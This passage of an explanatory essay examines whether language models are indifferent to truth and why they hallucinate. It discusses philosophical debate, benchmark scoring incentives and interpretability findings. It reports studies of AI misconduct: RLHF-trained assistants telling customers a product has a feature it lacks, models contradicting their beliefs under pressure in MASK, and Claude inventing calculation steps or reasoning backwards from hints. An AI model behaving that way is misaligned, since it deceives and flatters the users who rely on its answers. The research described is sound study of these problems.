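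Fisher's solution is to ask whether a model answers a factual question with a statement it has not first assessed for truth, rather than to treat the model as a speaker. By that standard language models can bullshit, but with suitable safeguards they need not. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond. It described photographers capturing the scene and Major emerging soaked and smiling. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. To Fisher, ChatGPT seemed to have begun checking its output. Two replies are weak evidence for that, since a model that had only been trained to reject strange premises would give the second answer without checking anything.

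Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) prefer to judge a model's output rather than the process behind it. Jeremy Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*, the slides for a philosophy talk. Models that developers have tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Comparing models with human bullshitters also humanises them, since models, unlike people, may be unable to care about the truth. And if everything a model produces is bullshit, the word no longer distinguishes bad answers from good ones. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both answers in Wyatt's example bullshit, although in one ChatGPT lists five philosophy articles that do not exist, and in the other Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, reviews a draft paper and finds real flaws that its author had missed.

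Wyatt builds on the work of the philosopher Florian Cova, who gives the example of a waiter in Nice describing sardines in oil as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The description is connected to the facts, but it is still bullshit. Under Wyatt's simpler definition, a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

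Wyatt's definition makes bullshit easier to identify, since nobody has to examine a program's attitudes, but it discards the distinction that made Frankfurt's idea interesting. Ann's answer of "Sydney" helps the tourist no more than Carl's does, so her honest error also counts as bullshit. The definition may suit people who want a word for useless answers, but it can't help explain why a model gives them.

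In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) tries to answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms, arguing that their critique has implausible implications and that its rhetoric harms teaching. In a shorter article for *Times Higher Education*, *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, he points out that someone who rehearses a play or sings a lyric is also indifferent to whether the words are true. That person isn't bullshitting, because they have no ulterior motive, and Routledge thinks chatbots have none either. The comparison is imperfect because chatbot users, unlike a play's audience, are often asking for information.

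His other argument compares a language model to a compass. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, a language model predicts likely words, but the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" also makes the sentence true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that ChatGPT can track truth indirectly, but they call this incidental. Nobody would call a compass's link to north incidental, because people make compasses to find their way. Whether a chatbot's link to truth is incidental depends on how much of its training rewards accuracy.

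Routledge cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent the year before. He also cites a University of Reading study in which markers failed to detect 94 per cent of AI-written coursework. He thinks the word "bullshit" encourages universities to ban AI or design assessments around it, when they should teach students to question its output. He prefers narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanation and "botlicking" for flattery. His figures show that a ban would be hard to enforce, but not that the word "bullshit" leads anyone to favour one. A lecturer could also use the word to persuade students to check what a chatbot tells them.

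### Measuring indifference

It is easier to test whether a language model's statements depend on its own estimate of what is true than whether it has attitudes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Bullshit Index" to measure this dependence in *Machine Bullshit*. For each of a set of statements, they record the model's belief, which is the probability it assigns to the statement being true, and its claim, which is 1 if the model says the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false. The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between beliefs and claims.

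Suppose that two models have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims:

| Belief that the statement is true | Model A claims | Model B claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | True |
| 0.8 | True | False |
| 0.2 | False | True |
| 0.1 | False | False |

The correlation is the difference between a model's average belief in the statements it calls true and its average belief in those it calls false, divided by the standard deviation of all its beliefs and multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of statements it calls true. Here the standard deviation is 0.354, and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5 because both models call half the statements true. For model A, the averages are 0.85 and 0.15, so the correlation is 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. For model B, they are 0.55 and 0.45, so the correlation is 0.14 and the index is about 0.86, which means that model B's claims have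 little to do with its beliefs.

A model that reversed all of model A's claims would have a correlation of −0.99 and the same index of 0.01. It would be lying, and a liar's claims depend on his beliefs as closely as an honest person's do. An honest error also leaves the index low, because the claim still matches the speaker's mistaken belief. Oddly, the index is undefined for a model that calls every statement true, although such a model looks like a very clear case of indifference.

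Liang and colleagues used the index to study the effect of post-training. In their simulated shop, an assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The researchers gave the assistant information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They compared the assistant's statements before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people rate highly. In this study, the training rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction.

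For Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent when the assistant had no information about the feature, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent when the assistant had information that it was missing. The index rose by about 0.29, while users became more satisfied. The model's beliefs had changed much less than its statements. The researchers wrote that the model had not so much become confused about the truth as "uncommitted to reporting it".

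These were small models, and companies do not train their assistants only to please the user on the spot, so the percentages should not be read as error rates for commercial chatbots. The missing feature also differs from Harold Coward's nonexistent book, because the assistant had been given the correct information and contradicted it, as a dishonest salesman might. The researchers also inferred the model's "belief" from its output, by asking it a multiple-choice question and taking the probability it gave to the first token of an answer. The index therefore compares two kinds of output, multiple-choice answers and statements to a customer.

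Even so, the experiment is a problem for Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argue that all language models are indifferent to truth because of how they work. The model's statements in the experiment followed the facts fairly well until a particular kind of training weakened the connection. This supports using the word "bullshit" for some models in some situations, and implies that indifference is a matter of degree.

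*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren and colleagues, separates honesty from accuracy. It uses neutral questions to find out what a model believes, then gives the model a reason to say something else. A model that repeats a mistaken belief under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate, and one that contradicts its belief counts as lying. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A good score on a test of factual knowledge is therefore poor evidence that a model will say what it believes.

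### Looking inside the model

Hicks, Humphries and Slater made a bolder claim in Scientific American, where they saw little reason to think that a chatbot's outputs "are connected to any kind of internal representation at all". Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it produces text, can test this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such work on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, traced how they affect one another, and altered some to see whether the answer changed.

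Researchers found a circuit that is on by default and leads the model to reply that it lacks enough information to answer. When a question mentions a familiar person, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal switches the circuit off and the model answers. When the name is unfamiliar, as with Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal, the model fairly consistently stated that Batkin plays chess.

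Even without interference, the signal sometimes suppresses the default refusal when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The model then produces something plausible and false. This might explain the Coward case, since Coward is a real scholar whose name probably appears in the training data, but nobody has traced how ChatGPT produced that answer.

The same model behaved more like Frankfurt's bullshitter on some arithmetic problems. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its working, and the researchers could see the intermediate step, the square root of 64, inside the model. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Anthropic calls this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. When the researchers hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from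 the hint and invented steps that led to that answer. The researchers' method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, so the model may have done the cosine calculation where they couldn't see it.

These findings count against the claim in Scientific American, at least for this model. Whether it answered a question about Batkin depended on an internal signal, and the researchers could change its response by changing that signal. The findings also count against the idea that designers aim only for convincing text, because Anthropic attributes its models' refusals to training against hallucination. But the signal tracks whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is only a rough guide to whether the model knows the answer, and an even rougher guide to whether the answer is true.

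Newer work by Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, reports a "mental workspace" in Claude holding "internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output". If a model can hold one thing internally and say another, it makes more sense to ask whether it is honest. However, information inside a model need not amount to a belief, and a model can use information without caring about it, just as a compass needle responds to the magnetic field without caring about north. If "indifferent" means that a model's answers do not depend on what it has learned about the world, the evidence shows that models are often not indifferent, and that training can make them more or less so. If it means that the model has no desire to tell the truth, finding a circuit that suppresses guesses does not settle the matter, because a program with no desires could contain the same circuit.

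## Why do models state falsehoods confidently, and can it be stopped?

### Marcus and the missing world model

A language model has no file on Harold Coward to consult before answering a question about him. Gary Marcus thinks this is why models hallucinate. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he argues that language models lack a "world model", a stable, updatable record of particular things and their properties. A customer database is a world model in this sense, as is the part of a chess program that records where each piece stands.

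Marcus's best example is the actor Harry Shearer, who was born in Los Angeles. An AI-written biography called him British, although thousands of web pages have it right. Marcus suggests in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", and that the model has no entry for Shearer that would override the association.

Marcus dates his warnings about hallucination to 2001. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Ernest Davis described how people reading a scene from the children's novel *Farmer Boy* build a mental record of Almanzo, Mr Thompson and the wallet, and revise it as things happen. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the rough locations of places could be read from a language model's internal activity. In *Muddles about models*, Marcus replied that such correlations are hit-or-miss and would put some places in the Atlantic. He repeated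 that AI is unlikely to be trustworthy without explicit models like the mental record that readers build.

He also uses chess as an example, because its rules are fixed and every large model has trained on them. ChatGPT gave him the correct rule that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that illegal move in a game with one of his readers. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to attempt an illegal move after only four moves.

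Marcus's remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and records. In the chess program Stockfish, for example, a neural network judges how good a position is, while ordinary code stores the board and generates the possible moves. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus defend this approach against the view that "scaling is all you need". For book recommendations, the equivalent of Stockfish's stored board would be a library catalogue linking authors to their books.

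The Shearer case counts against the view that models err only where data are scarce. A missing record also doesn't explain why a model would answer confidently, because a program with no entry for Shearer could respond "I don't know" when asked where he was born.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech have tried to explain both the errors and the confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) sets out their theory. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises it for *Nature* and adds an experiment.

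The theory compares writing with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this test come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test: it counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a fixed threshold, 1/|E|. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that does badly on this test must also write errors:

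err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of statements that it misjudges in the is-it-valid test.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among all the plausible ones.
- δ measures miscalibration. Take every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives these statements and their actual share of the training text.

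Suppose the only plausible statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person, and the model has no information about which is right. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and so classifies every date as invalid. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the one valid date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

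A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors. The formula allows for this, because if that reply never appears in the training text, δ is 1 and the formula sets no minimum error rate. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, however. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the above-threshold statements up or down together would reduce the training penalty, so good training should already have made that adjustment. Kalai and colleagues point to GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

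The theory predicts a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If many birthdays appear only once in the data, many others probably don't appear at all.

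The full theorem subtracts corrections from the 20 per cent. With a billion training examples, the corrections are about one percentage point, leaving a minimum of 19 per cent for a calibrated model. With a million examples, they are about 12 points, leaving 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the relationship.

The birthday result does not cover the most notorious hallucinations, the references that chatbots have often invented. Authors and libraries mention published works repeatedly, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a poor model may be to blame, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Marcus makes a very similar point about Shearer.

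A better model can fix some errors of this kind without consulting a database. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. The model receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D.

### Why the guessing survives post-training

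Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have a reason to limit this training, because the best-known tests grade answers only as right or wrong. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, but it earns nothing for saying "I don't know". They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, on which "I don't know" would probably earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

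Exam boards have long had a solution, which is to deduct marks for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes guessing worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 75 per cent as 2.)

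OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. Per hundred questions, they would score as follows:

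| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

A penalty of one twentieth of a point is enough to put the newer model ahead. But with a penalty of 1 point or more, both models do worse than a program that declines every question, which would score 0.

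This rescoring is a little unfair, because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question. They want the main benchmarks to adopt these rubrics, since specialist hallucination tests have little influence on which models look best. When they reran the comparison for *Nature* without a rubric, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6 to 16.0 per cent. When they told both models that only correct answers counted and to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8 to 20.2 per cent. Without the rubric, it had abstained on some questions that it could have answered correctly.

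### The Nature experiment

In a talk about the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version tested whether open rubrics would make a remedy for hallucination look better on a scoreboard. The remedy was a simple consistency check in which a model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

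Kalai and colleagues tried this with four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each cell gives the average score per question without the check and then with it:

| Model | No rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
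| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary grading, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who adopted it would fall in the rankings. Under open rubrics, it raised every score. The gains in the middle column came from having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, since abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty.

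The check also raised all four models' scores when the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without stating it. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A hidden penalty would therefore be enough to reward caution. Stating the penalty also lets one test measure both how accurately a model answers and whether it becomes more cautious when errors carry a larger penalty. None of the four models was good at being cautious. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9.

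The experiment shows which behaviour each scoring system rewards, but not that developers train models to guess because of leaderboards, or that new leaderboards would change what they do. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample to the theory, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on half the questions and rankings were still based mainly on accuracy.

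### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some theorists have offered proofs that no language model can avoid hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument, a standard tool in the theory of computation. They numbered the language models and all possible questions, then defined the correct answer to question n as one that none of the first n models would give. The tenth model is therefore wrong about the tenth question and every later one, and every other model is wrong from its own number onwards.

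The proof is valid, but it counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore shows that no program can answer every question correctly, which is much weaker than showing that every program must state falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier form of the birthday result, for calibrated models. Their theorem left out abstention and the user's question, which the later papers added. Kalai and colleagues now say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining alone. Their counterexample is a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only what it can with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

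Such a program would also be of little use, so the practical question is how many good answers a model must lose to avoid bad ones. The consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by ten percentage points. A model can lose fewer good answers by better estimating which of its answers are correct, which may be easier than learning more. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know", whereas a model that has learned some Māori has to estimate how reliable its answers are.

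### Would users accept "I don't know"?

The best-known objection to OpenAI's proposal is commercial. In *The Conversation* in September 2025, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that said "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their questions. He added that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation. The consistency check, for example, requires generating two answers and comparing them instead of generating one.

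Xing's forecast about users is a conjecture, but *Machine Bullshit* gives it some support. In the paper's simulated shop, customers became more satisfied as the assistant became less truthful. If users reward confident answers, changing the benchmarks will remove only one incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that avoids guessing when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer might still guess when the question doesn't.

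### Error rates in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis lets models abstain on its factual test, AA-Omniscience, whose "hallucination rate" is easy to misread as the share of all questions answered wrongly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include abstentions and partial answers. On an earlier version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. It therefore failed to answer 43 of every 100 questions correctly, and gave wrong answers to about 37 of them (86 per cent of 43).

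The website Live in the Future, which reported those figures, made this mistake when it divided 86 by 57 and concluded that GPT-5.5 gave about 1.5 confident wrong answers for every correct one. The true ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining its published figures from about the start of November gives the following approximate breakdown for two leading models:

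| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Binary grading would rank Fable first, while a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer puts Gemini ahead. But a model that knows very little can still have a low hallucination rate if it declines to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1 per cent.

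Accuracy has risen quickly. The best model scored 56 per cent in Artificial Analysis's figures from March 2026. By November the best score was 68 per cent, on a revised test without the easiest questions.

Long conversations are harder for models. *HalluHard* (2026) tests them on 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and coding. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference given for it fails or if the content isn't properly grounded. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and in more than 30 per cent with it. That model is now a year old, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show that web search solved only part of the problem.

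Leaderboards have begun to change as Kalai and colleagues wanted. In its main Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10 per cent of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5 per cent to avoiding hallucination. Its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion.

### Marcus's case against this record

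Marcus predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI "will soon flame out", and he was wrong. His stronger claims about what language models can do have also held up badly, including his statement in the 2025 essay that "Everything that they do is through mimicry". In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Fable 5.2 had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. A formal proof of that length has to use thousands of definitions consistently, which a program that only strung together plausible fragments could not do.

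Whether such a model contains a world model depends partly on the definition. Communications of the ACM's *Language models wrestle with gaps in understanding* reports that the philosopher Ben Levinstein thinks language models do build reasonable world models, though these don't prevent egregious mistakes. Marcus's definition requires explicit records that someone could inspect and update, which language models still lack. But Gemini 4 Carbon's results suggest that a model can avoid most false answers by abstaining, and the "known name" signals inside Claude 3.5 Haiku show one way a network can do this without a database.

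The proofs fit Marcus's remedy much better than his diagnosis. A proof checker, like the code that tracks the board in Stockfish, is a symbolic program with explicit rules, and it rejects a false step however plausible it looks. Marcus had already cited AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, as a sign that the future was neurosymbolic. Outside mathematics and software, checkers can check less. A legal database could have shown Mata's lawyers that their cases did not exist, but not whether a real case supported their argument.
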